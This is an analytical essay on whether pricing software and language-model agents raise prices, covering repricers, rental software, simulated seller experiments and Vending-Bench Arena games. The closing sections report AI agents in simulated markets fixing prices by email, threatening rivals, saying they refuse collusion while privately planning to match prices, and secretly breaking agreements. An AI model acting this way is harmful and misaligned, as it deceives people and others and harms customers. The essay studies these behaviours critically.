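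*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* has better evidence on the effect of adoption, because Leon Musolff compared prices before and after sellers started using a repricer. The new users cut their own prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Some sellers may have bought the software because they had already decided to compete harder, in which case it was partly just how they carried out that decision. Still, this is the clearest case of pricing software lowering prices.

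Prices fall because the repricers are set to undercut each other. If two kiosks each have a repricer set to charge 5 cents less than the other, their prices drop in turn until one reaches the lowest price its owner allows. This is bad for the owners, so the companies that sell repricers developed "resetting" rules. At a quiet hour, when a high price loses few sales, the program raises the price sharply. The rival's repricer, still set to stay 5 cents below, raises its price too, and both prices start falling again from a higher level.

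Musolff found that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both the competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%. A fall of 9.67% followed by a rise of 11.4% would take a price of $100 to about $100.60. The two estimates come from different sets of products, so this calculation is rough, but it suggests that resetting can undo most or all of the initial benefit to customers.

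Prices under resetting rules move in cycles, and Musolff's model predicts that the average over a cycle will be the monopoly price. For the kiosks, that could mean starting each day at 6.5 and drifting down to 4.5, with an average of 5.5. A customer who bought in the evening would think competition was working well. Cycles were relatively rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricer. But the model also suggests that cycles could become much more common, and prices much higher, if the available tools stay the same.

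Competition over advertising could change the result. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) combines simulations with a large set of Amazon data, and finds that greater use of algorithms is associated with lower prices where customers find it hard to search. Amazon sellers bid against each other for advertising. If their algorithms learn to bid less, their costs fall, and they can pass some of the saving on to customers. The kiosks have no advertising costs to cut, but an online shop run by an agent usually does.

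### A faster seller can raise prices without collusion

The resetting rule works because the rival responds automatically. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, argue that automatic responses can raise prices even when no seller tries to get another to charge more. They collected more than three million price observations for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large online retailers. Some retailers could change prices much more often than others and had software that responded to rivals. These faster retailers had lower prices.

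The kiosks show how speed can have this effect. Suppose the first kiosk sets its price once each morning and the second has software that responds at once with its best reply, which is 3 plus a quarter of the first kiosk's price. If the first kiosk raises its price by 1, it would normally lose two sales. But the second kiosk now raises its own price by a quarter, which sends some customers back, so the first loses only 1.75. Its sales come to 13 − 1.75p, and its best price satisfies

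13 − 1.75p = 1.75 × (p − 1), which gives p = 4.21.

The second kiosk responds with 4.05. Both prices are above the competitive price of 4, the faster kiosk charges less, and both kiosks earn more than before. Neither has threatened the other or given up current profit to earn more later.

A cruder rule raises prices further. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose software always stays $3 below its rival. This sounds like aggressive competition. But suppose the second kiosk always charges 0.30 less than the first. The first kiosk can no longer win customers by cutting its price, because the second will cut by the same amount. It loses only one sale for each increase of 1, just as a joint owner would, so its best price satisfies

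9.7 − p = p − 1, which gives p = 5.35.

| How the second kiosk sets its price | First kiosk's price | Second kiosk's price | First kiosk's daily profit | Second kiosk's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the first | 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Best reply, straight after the first | 4.21 | 4.05 | 18.08 | 18.65 |
| Always 0.30 below the first | 5.35 | 5.05 | 18.92 | 21.26 |

The undercutting rule works only if the second kiosk keeps to it. Once the first charges 5.35, the second would earn 22.28 today by dropping its price to about 4.34. A repricer with a fixed rule won't do this, which is why the Brookings article describes the retailer as tying its own hands. An agent that reconsiders its price every hour can't commit as easily, though it could install a repricer and leave it alone.

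Brown and MacKay's data show that retailers differ in how fast they change prices and that the faster ones are cheaper. Their conclusion that speed raises the general price level comes from their model, since they did not observe the same market before and after the software arrived. Faster retailers might be cheaper for other reasons, such as lower costs. However, MacKay and a co-author stress in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article, that the model produces high prices from standard features of software that the largest online retailers already use.

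### Rents set by the same software

Apartment managers in the United States began using pricing software around 2005. The two main products, YieldStar and LRO, recommend a rent for each type of apartment, and managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of the recommendations. RealPage, which makes YieldStar, bought LRO in December 2017 and settled a US government antitrust lawsuit in November 2025.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had a record of who used which pricing product, which the German study lacked. They assembled it from conference surveys, press releases and management companies' social media pages, then matched it to yearly rents and occupancy in 37,216 buildings across 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, a quarter of the buildings used pricing software, including buildings run by each of the 20 largest management companies.

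The software helped managers respond to demand. In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, buildings that used it charged about 4% less than similar buildings that didn't, and they seem to have kept more apartments occupied. In 2015, when demand was strong, buildings with the software charged nearly 3% more and had more vacancies. Managers without the software were slower to notice either change. Tenants gained from the software in the recession and lost in the recovery, but in both cases rents moved closer to what tenants would pay.

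Coordination would also raise rents in a boom, so Calder-Wang and Kim needed another way to look for it. They compared neighbourhoods where different shares of apartments used the same product. If the software only improves responses to demand, rents and occupancy among its users should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. If it coordinates their pricing, rents should rise while occupancy falls. They found the second pattern. When the share of nearby apartments using the same product rose by 10 percentage points, rents were about 0.4% higher for YieldStar users and 0.7% higher for LRO users, and occupancy was about half a percentage point lower. The share using the other product made no detectable difference to rents.

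Higher costs could produce the same pattern, and researchers can't see a building's costs. Similarly, an outsider who sees both kiosks charge 5.5, and who knows how customers respond to prices, can't tell whether the kiosks are competing without knowing what a drink costs them. The price fits equally well with competition at a cost of 3.25 per drink or joint profit maximisation at a cost of 1.

More data can distinguish the two stories. Suppose a third kiosk opens across the street and wholesale prices stay the same. The cost of a drink implied by the correct story should not change, while the cost implied by the wrong one will appear to jump. Calder-Wang and Kim applied a version of this test to ten cities. They estimated how tenants choose between buildings, calculated the costs each story implied, and checked which set of costs was less related to the competition around each building.

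For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same product over competition between them. It found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the test could not clearly distinguish competition from full coordination among all the merged company's customers.

The estimated effect in 2019 was about $25 a month on an average rent of $1,800, or 1.4%. Across the 4.2 million apartments that use the software, that is about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its own monthly figure. In slides for a US government conference that February, Calder-Wang and Kim led with $53 per apartment, the estimate for full coordination among all of the merged company's customers. The $25 figure is the better estimate of what happened, although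 applying it nationwide assumes that the ten cities are typical.

The effect may be so much smaller than among German petrol stations partly because 79% of tenants who left a building in the study moved to rental housing outside the study. Landlords gain from coordinating only if the tenants one of them drives away rent from another in the group. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) add in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* that a building with few empty apartments can't take in many of a rival's tenants, so the two have less competition to suppress. An article from the trade publisher PYMNTS uses this argument to explain the small estimate. A kiosk with a full refrigerator can serve many of a rival's customers, so two kiosks could gain more from coordinating than two nearly full apartment buildings.

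Froeb and colleagues show in theory that sharing occupancy data can strengthen competition, because each landlord can then respond to current market conditions. So pooling rivals' data doesn't necessarily raise prices. In a preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from collusion. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates only the harm from coordination, so it doesn't measure the software's overall effect on rents.

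One result doesn't fit well with the claim that the software coordinates rents. When RealPage bought LRO, neighbourhoods where the two products had split the market were left with a single supplier. Coordination through that supplier should have pushed rents up there, but Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. They think this is because RealPage kept the two systems separate, and they cite the company's statements in support. They acknowledge that the result would look the same if the software had never coordinated anyone.

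They do not claim to know how the coordination arose. RealPage says that the software uses pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate how sensitive tenants are to price. That sensitivity depends on whether buildings raise rents alone or together. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3% of its tenants, but if all the buildings in the study do so together, they lose only 1.3%. Software that used the second number to price a single building would recommend coordinated rents even if nobody had programmed it to coordinate. A kiosk makes the same mistake when it misjudges how sensitive its customers are to price because its rival's price always moves with its own.

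The supplier's incentives don't settle the question either. Calder-Wang and Kim cite Harrington's argument that a supplier should recommend competitive rents, because a landlord who pays for software that recommends high rents will lose tenants to rivals who don't use it. They respond that once many landlords use the software, coordinated rents make it more valuable to existing customers and harder for them to give up. A supplier of AI agents that run shops could face the same change in incentives as it grows.

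### Why the nearest rivals matter most

In both the petrol and the rental study, prices rose most where a seller's close rivals also used pricing software. A petrol station that adopted it while a neighbour did not earned no higher margin, and an Amazon seller that switched to a repricer usually cut its price. In Brown and MacKay's model, by contrast, one fast seller is enough to raise prices, but only if the slower seller anticipates how the faster one will respond.

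The citywide share of shops that use agents is therefore a poor guide to what customers will pay. Suppose a city has many street corners with two kiosks each, and each owner decides independently whether to use an agent. When a quarter of the kiosks use agents, only one corner in sixteen has two. When half do, one corner in four has two, and at 90%, about four in five do. If prices rise only where both kiosks have agents, the effect will be hard to detect at first and will then spread quickly.

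Adoption also varies widely between local markets. In 2019, a quarter of the buildings in Calder-Wang and Kim's data used pricing software, but in Irvine, California, 72 of the 78 buildings did. A national average would hide a market like Irvine. It could also hide a district where one landlord, franchise or software company recommends the same agent to every shop.

None of the software in these studies was a language model. The programs set or recommended prices, while people still chose the products and dealt with suppliers. A language model starts with a good deal of information about pricing, so it may be able to set prices without years of experimentation or fixed rules. Its effect on prices could be larger or smaller than the effects measured here, and the field data don't show which.

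That effect will be harder to measure than it was for petrol. Assad and colleagues could detect pricing software because stations had priced differently before they adopted it, but a shop that an agent has run since it opened has no earlier prices to compare. Researchers will need owners or suppliers to disclose which agent runs each shop and when it took over.

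## Do language models raise prices when they set them against each other?

Q-learning agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a price. A language model may need far fewer, because the text it trained on already covers pricing, rivals and price wars. Economists have put language models into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning to see what prices they choose.

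Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the experiment on which most later studies build. Two sellers each offer one product, which costs them 1 to supply. Their prices determine how many customers each one gets:

seller 1's share of customers = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1), where A = e^((2 − price) / 0.25) for each seller.

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. In this market the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

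Each seller has its own agent, and the agents cannot exchange messages. Every period, each agent receives a short instruction, the cost of the product, a rough upper limit for the price, and up to 100 periods of history, which shows both sellers' prices but only its own sales and profit. Language models keep no memory between calls, so the agent also receives the plans and insights it wrote in the previous period. It returns an explanation, new plans and insights, and a price. It never sees the demand formula and is not told that its rival is a computer. After 300 periods, the researchers average the prices from the last 50 and compare that average with 1.47 and 1.92.

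The instruction made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention retaliation or price wars. With GPT-4 running both sellers, prices ended above the competitive level, even when the researchers made demand fluctuate or gave one seller a better product.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, equivalent to about 5.1 for the two kiosks. The median was 1.72. The sellers gained only 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned, which suggests that in some runs their prices were too high or too far apart to raise profits.

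### What a few words can change

Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 two versions of the instruction that differed only in the last few lines. In one, they repeated that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Agents given the reminder about lower prices charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Without it, prices were much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The agents without the reminder still knew that a lower price sells more, because they said so when the researchers asked, so the wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. An owner choosing between these two instructions would probably not realise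 that the choice affects how hard the shop competes.

Fish and colleagues also paired an agent that had the reminder with one that didn't. Both prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent with the reminder charged less and earned more. Its owner would therefore have no reason to object to the wording, which the rival's owner would have reason to copy.

### Plans to avoid a price war

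The agents' written plans may help explain why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Such sentences were more common under the instruction that led to higher prices.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They rewound each simulation to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose its price again. On average the new price was 0.039 higher, which is about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Inserting a plan to undercut the rival lowered the price by almost the same amount. The plans therefore influenced prices, but the effect was modest, and fewer than 0.3% of the agents' sentences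 mentioned price wars. The wish to avoid one probably explains only part of the result.

It is less clear that a price war would have followed if one seller had cut its price. Under the instruction that led to higher prices, a rival's cut of 10 cents lowered the agent's next price by about 1 cent, and by about 2 cents in total over the following periods. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that agents reward high prices and punish low ones. But a kiosk that maximizes only today's profit would respond to a 10-cent cut with a cut of 2.5 cents, because its best reply is 3 plus a quarter of the rival's price. In the simulated market, the same kind of seller would respond with a cut of 2 to 4 cents. The agents' response was no stronger than this, so it can't show that punishment kept prices high.

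### How far ahead the agents look

Tacit collusion should disappear when agents count only today's profit. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this by writing a discount factor into the instruction. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95. The tests used an open DeepSeek model in the same market. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Each result in the table averages ten runs.

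| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two agents with a discount factor of 0 | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient agent, one with a discount factor of 0 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

The first three rows match the theory well. Fish and colleagues found that telling their agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit left the average price at 1.69. This need not contradict the theory, because the instruction calls for only mild impatience, which should leave an agent's discount factor above the kiosks' threshold of about one half.

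The mixed pair is the most relevant to a shopping street, where one owner may want cash this week and another may be building a business. The short-horizon agent kept pricing slightly below its rival. The patient agent lowered its price to about 1.65 and held it there, describing this in its written explanations as a way to avoid a price war.

When only one agent could see its rival's prices, the other settled at 1.60 and didn't react to anything. The agent with the extra information tried slightly higher prices and, when its rival didn't follow, ended at 1.55. Keppo and colleagues conclude that restricting access to competitors' data could help customers. That may work for confidential data such as other landlords' rents, but shops display their prices publicly, in stores and online.

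Keppo and colleagues also paired the language model with a Q-learning agent, and prices stayed only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. They suggest this could explain why German petrol stations' margins rose only where all the local stations had adopted pricing software. A simpler explanation for the low prices is that the Q-learning agents had trained only against each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that such agents also lose most of their high prices when they are paired with an unfamiliar Q-learning agent.

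The word "fragility" in the title fits the DeepSeek model better than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the other model that Keppo and colleagues tried. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31, far more than the monopoly price of 1.92. Pairing a patient agent with a short-horizon one lowered the price to 2.00, and unequal information lowered it to 2.09, both still above the monopoly price. Two short-horizon agents charged only 1.05, although each could have earned more that same day by charging more. Each figure comes from just five runs, but the results suggest that the same instruction can have much more extreme effects in one model than in another.

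### What the agents can see

Owners also choose what information their agent receives and how often it decides. Bichler and colleagues tested two designs in their market with identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets every customer and most standard learning algorithms eventually compete the price down.

In one design, the agent posts a price every period after reading a full record of past prices, including its rival's. When two such agents competed, customers kept 15% of the gains from trade, which is the gap between what a product costs the seller and the most customers would pay for it. In the other design, the agent sees a summary of its own sales and profits but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigns a probability to each price on a list, and a program draws prices using those probabilities. When two of these agents competed, customers kept 95% of the gains.

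Bichler and colleagues tested which of these differences matters by changing one feature at a time in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Replacing single prices with probabilities left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the increase over the competitive price. When they changed all the features together, prices ended only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Individual runs varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

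When the agents had full records and visible prices, at least 96% of their written plans discussed the rival. With summaries and hidden prices, at most 6% did, and the agents wrote mainly about which prices had earned them money. An agent that doesn't think about its rival has no reason to keep its price high for the rival's sake.

Hiding prices from only one of the sellers is less reliable at keeping prices down. In a single run of 300 periods, an agent with full information kept returning to a high price. Its rival, which saw only its own results, found that it could sell at high prices and raised its price to just below the first agent's. The average price was more than halfway from the competitive level to the highest price allowed, and the agent with less information earned 71% of the profit.

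A language model can also push up the prices set by much simpler software. Bichler and colleagues tested one against a rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a period without a sale. The model matched the rule's price from the third period on, so the two sellers split the customers. Because the rule then made a sale every period, it kept raising its price. The model followed, and by period 21 both were charging the maximum. This was again a single run, but many shops already use repricers with fixed rules, which could be similarly predictable.

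Whether owners will want such agents depends on how much the agents earn against existing software. The design based on summaries earned 71 to 72% of the profit against four standard learning algorithms over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. Customers benefit from this undercutting. The design that posts a price every period did worse against algorithms that could work out what other prices would have earned. One such algorithm kept its price just below the agent's and took 71% of the profit.

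### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they compare all of these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so these percentages understate the markups and don't show that adding sellers restores competition.

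The reason is that each seller has a smaller share of the customers. Under the demand formula above, the competitive price works out at

1 + 0.25 / (1 − s),

where s is each seller's share. With two sellers s is 0.47, which gives a price of 1.47. With four it is about 0.25, which gives 1.33. The monopoly price moves the other way, because more customers find a product they like and a joint owner can charge more.

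| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Increase as reported | Increase over the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price, and four or five stayed well above the competitive one. The figure for five is probably too low, because their prices never came close enough together to end a run, and in such cases Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price in the final period. Adding sellers beyond three lowered prices. Prices also took longer to converge with more sellers, averaging 195 periods with two and 542 with four.

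### Four sellers on the same model or on different ones

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets with four sellers in more detail. It used the cheapest current model from each of four providers (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek), with as little reasoning as each model allowed. The instruction was a shortened version of the one that had led to higher prices in the GPT-4 experiment. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. The table shows profit on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the monopoly level). The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

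| The four sellers | Average price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| 1 of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Some sellers charged high prices and still earned low profits. Four GPT sellers usually charged so much that customers stopped buying, so they earned less than they would have under competition. Each agent kept moving its price a little towards the others', and in 14 of the 20 runs prices drifted well above the monopoly level. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. A regulator who looked for collusion by checking for high profits would miss both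 cases, even though they are worse for customers than a successful cartel.

In Lee's experiment, four Claude or Gemini sellers earned much higher profits than the small price increase that Keppo and colleagues report for four sellers would suggest. Most of this apparent conflict comes from the benchmark and the model. Keppo and colleagues report an 11% increase, but measured against the right competitive price it is 23%, which is 42% of the way to the monopoly price. They also used a DeepSeek model, and four DeepSeek sellers in Lee's experiment got only 24% of the way, compared with 80% for Claude. The two DeepSeek models are different, so we shouldn't expect the results to match exactly. But both studies found moderate increases with DeepSeek, and the choice of model mattered about as much as the number of sellers.

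Bichler and colleagues also tested more than two sellers, mostly with a Gemini model. Three agents that posted a price every period went through cycles of undercutting and recovery. Four such agents reached the highest allowed price after 74 periods and stayed there. These were single runs, so they show that four sellers can collude, but not that four do so more easily than three.

Mixing the models in a market had no consistent effect. Across Lee's mixed markets, profits were slightly lower than in the single-model markets, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a 2025 study, similarly found that mixed groups of sellers were not always less prone to collude than single-model groups. In Lee's experiment, adding Gemini generally raised profits, while the market with one seller on each model ended near the competitive level in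 half of its runs. The results for individual pairs of models are tentative because none remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### The seller that leads earns less

Gemini raised prices because it opened every run at 3.00, while Claude always opened at 2.50. The agents adjusted to each other for about 30 periods, and then Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing their prices. The price the market settled at therefore depended heavily on the opening prices and on how far the agents came down from them.

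Once the market had settled, the leader did little to defend its position. When a rival newly undercut it after period 30, Gemini lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller a much larger profit, which Lee measured at 87% on the scale in the table, compared with 59% for each Gemini seller.

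The same thing happened in the GPT-4 pair with different instructions and in most of the mixed pairs that Bichler and colleagues ran. The agent that kept its price high allowed the other to charge slightly less and sell more. The higher-priced agent can still earn more than it would under full competition. If one kiosk charged 5.5 and the other 5.2, they would make about 18.9 and 21.4 a day, compared with 18 each at the competitive price.

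This gives owners an incentive to switch agents, which the experiments leave out. DeepSeek earned more than its partner in all three of its two-model pairings, so an owner who knew this would choose DeepSeek. If all four owners did so, the average price would be about 1.51, the lowest of the four single-model markets. High prices that depend on one shop earning less than its neighbours may therefore not last once owners compare results. They could last much longer if owners never see their rivals' profits, or if one supplier provides the agents for all the shops.

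### Instructions tuned on market results

A supplier of agents could also improve its standard instructions by looking at how much money its customers make. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) simulated this for pairs of sellers. Both sellers' agents used the same model and the same instructions, which were blank at first. After each round of simulated markets, another language model read the full records and rewrote the shared instructions. Tian told it to give general advice instead of specific prices, and forbade it to use the instructions for secret communication between the sellers.

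Prices were already above the competitive level before the tuning, and total profit hardly changed over three rounds. But prices became steadier, and the two sellers divided the profit more evenly, so each came closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. The rewritten instructions advised keeping a stable discount relative to the other seller and avoiding identical prices. They had a similar effect in markets that weren't used in the tuning.

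The evidence is thin, with one statistically significant improvement in the final round, but it suggests a realistic way for high prices to last longer. A supplier's software could keep whichever instructions produced good results for all its customers together. If those customers compete with each other, good results include high prices, so the software could coordinate them without anyone asking it to. A supplier that tuned the instructions for one shop at a time would probably end up with different ones, because a single shop can profit greatly by undercutting a neighbour.

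*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, January 2026) considers two sellers that use the same model. Tian cites it among the studies in which language-model agents reach prices above the competitive level. Sharing a model is evidently not enough to produce high prices, since four DeepSeek sellers mostly competed. But when sellers share a model, one update by its supplier could change how all of them set prices.

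### From simulated sellers to a street of shops

These experiments largely answer the objection that learning programs are too slow to matter. Markets with four Claude sellers settled on a price within 10 to 15 periods, or about two weeks for shops that change their prices once a day. The experiments also show that high prices can arise without the owners wanting them, or even knowing that their agents pay attention to each other.

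These results are a less reliable guide to how high prices would be in a real market. The same pair of sellers could end at a price of 1.05 or 2.31 depending on the horizon in the instruction, and average prices among four sellers ranged from 1.41 to 2.62 depending on the models. Nobody knows which instructions and models owners will choose, so we have no good way to pick one of these numbers as a forecast.

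The simulated shops were also unusually easy to run. Each one sold a single product at a constant, known cost and never ran out of stock. Its agent only had to set a price, and in most of the experiments it received an accurate table of its rivals' prices every time. The agents that have run real shops also had to find suppliers, deal with complaints and resist requests for discounts. One of them, Claudius, rarely raised a price even when demand was high. A busy agent might overlook a rival's price cut, which would make high prices harder to sustain. But it might also leave a high price unchanged for weeks because nothing prompted a review.

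The number of sellers in these experiments was fixed throughout, so they can't show how agents that have settled on a high price would treat a newcomer. Suppose the two kiosks charge 5.5 and each earns 20.25 a day. A third kiosk would have a reason to open on the same corner if it could cover its rent at that price. The results with four and five sellers suggest that prices might then fall.

The models may also recognise the test. Researchers have published results from this market, with the same cost and demand formula, since at least 2020, and newer models may have trained on those papers. Fish and colleagues partly guarded against this by multiplying all the prices by 3.2 or 10 in two thirds of their runs. Keppo and colleagues, like Lee, kept the original numbers in their main experiments. A model that has learned what sellers in this market usually charge could reach a high price more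 quickly than it would in a shop with unfamiliar customers.

The agents in nearly all of these experiments could influence each other only through the prices they posted. The exception was *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, where sellers colluded more when they could send messages. An agent that runs a real shop usually has an email account and can write to its competitors.

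## What do AI-run shops do when they can write to their rivals?

An agent that can email its rivals can propose a price increase instead of raising its own price and waiting for them to follow. Andon Labs lets agents do this in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of *Vending-Bench 2*. Several agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own final balance.

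These agents do much more than the sellers in the pricing experiments, who only chose a price. They look for wholesalers by email, some of whom quote unreasonable prices or try to change the deal after agreeing to it. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Price competition is fiercer than it was between the two kiosks. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so a small price cut can win most of the sales.

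When Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the company told each agent that it was "competing against other agents" with machines in the same place. It also threatened to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page summarising Anthropic's safety report on the model.

### Price agreements by email

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 played against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, then wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" This explicit collusion made the four sellers a cartel.

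Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, joined cartels less often than earlier Claude models. In one case it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals that strayed from the agreed prices, telling one that it and a third seller had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival "would bleed out first" in a price war. These threats were explicit, whereas in the experiments without messages it was hard to tell whether agents were punishing price cuts at all.

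In June, Andon Labs ran five games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 had called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same game it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and each was more than twice as likely to be about coordinating.

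Claude Opus 5 went further in July, when it proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol also suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

Models had formed cartels in earlier games, but none colluded in the four games Andon Labs ran in September between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

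Agents in the Arena can always write to each other, so these games can't show how much the messages matter. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a 2025 study, is better evidence because it compared language-model sellers that could message each other with sellers that couldn't. In a double auction, sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade takes place when the two meet. The sellers colluded more when they could send messages. Some models were more inclined to collude than others, and oversight and pressure from a superior also affected how much the sellers colluded.

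Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar comparison in a simpler market. Three to eight agents sold a product that cost them all the same, and each was to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public board of listings. Messages therefore make it easier to collude, especially to find a price everyone will keep to, but removing messages doesn't guarantee competition.

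A competition authority that reads only the shops' emails can also be misled. NeuronFeed, an AI news site, reports that Fable 5 once turned down a cartel with the words "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices" while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

Some agents tried to control a rival's prices by becoming its supplier. Fable 5 planned to make one competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate that shop's prices. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus 5 began wholesaling without being told to and offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A shop that depends on a rival for stock may find such a deal harder to break than a promise made by email.

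### Broken promises

Many of the agreements didn't last. In the six July games, Opus 5 broke 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 once abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut it.

Secretly undercutting an agreed price is very profitable when customers buy whatever is cheapest. Suppose three machines sell identical drinks at an agreed price and share the customers equally. If one cuts its price by a cent, it gets every customer. If the others take a week to respond, it earns about as much in that week as it would have in three weeks at the agreed price. The others would then have to keep the price at cost for more than two weeks to make the cheating unprofitable. A vague or slow threat to do this may not deter anyone, and an agent with less than three weeks of the year left would still profit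 from cheating.

Email helps sellers agree on a price but does little to make them keep to it. No court would enforce a price-fixing agreement, and an agent that will lie to its suppliers has little reason to be honest with its rivals. Customers may still pay more until a cartel breaks down, and the agents can then quickly agree on a new price by email.

### The most collusive agents did not win

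Opus 5 averaged $11,182 on *Vending-Bench 2*, where it ran alone and had nobody to collude with. In the Arena, against rivals, it averaged about $7,000, according to TechFeed, and finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Some press reports made its misconduct look very profitable by attributing the higher figure to the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported a record $11,182 from a year of competition, and Vending Times made the same mistake.

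| Agent | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference | Cartels in these games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% | No |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% | No |

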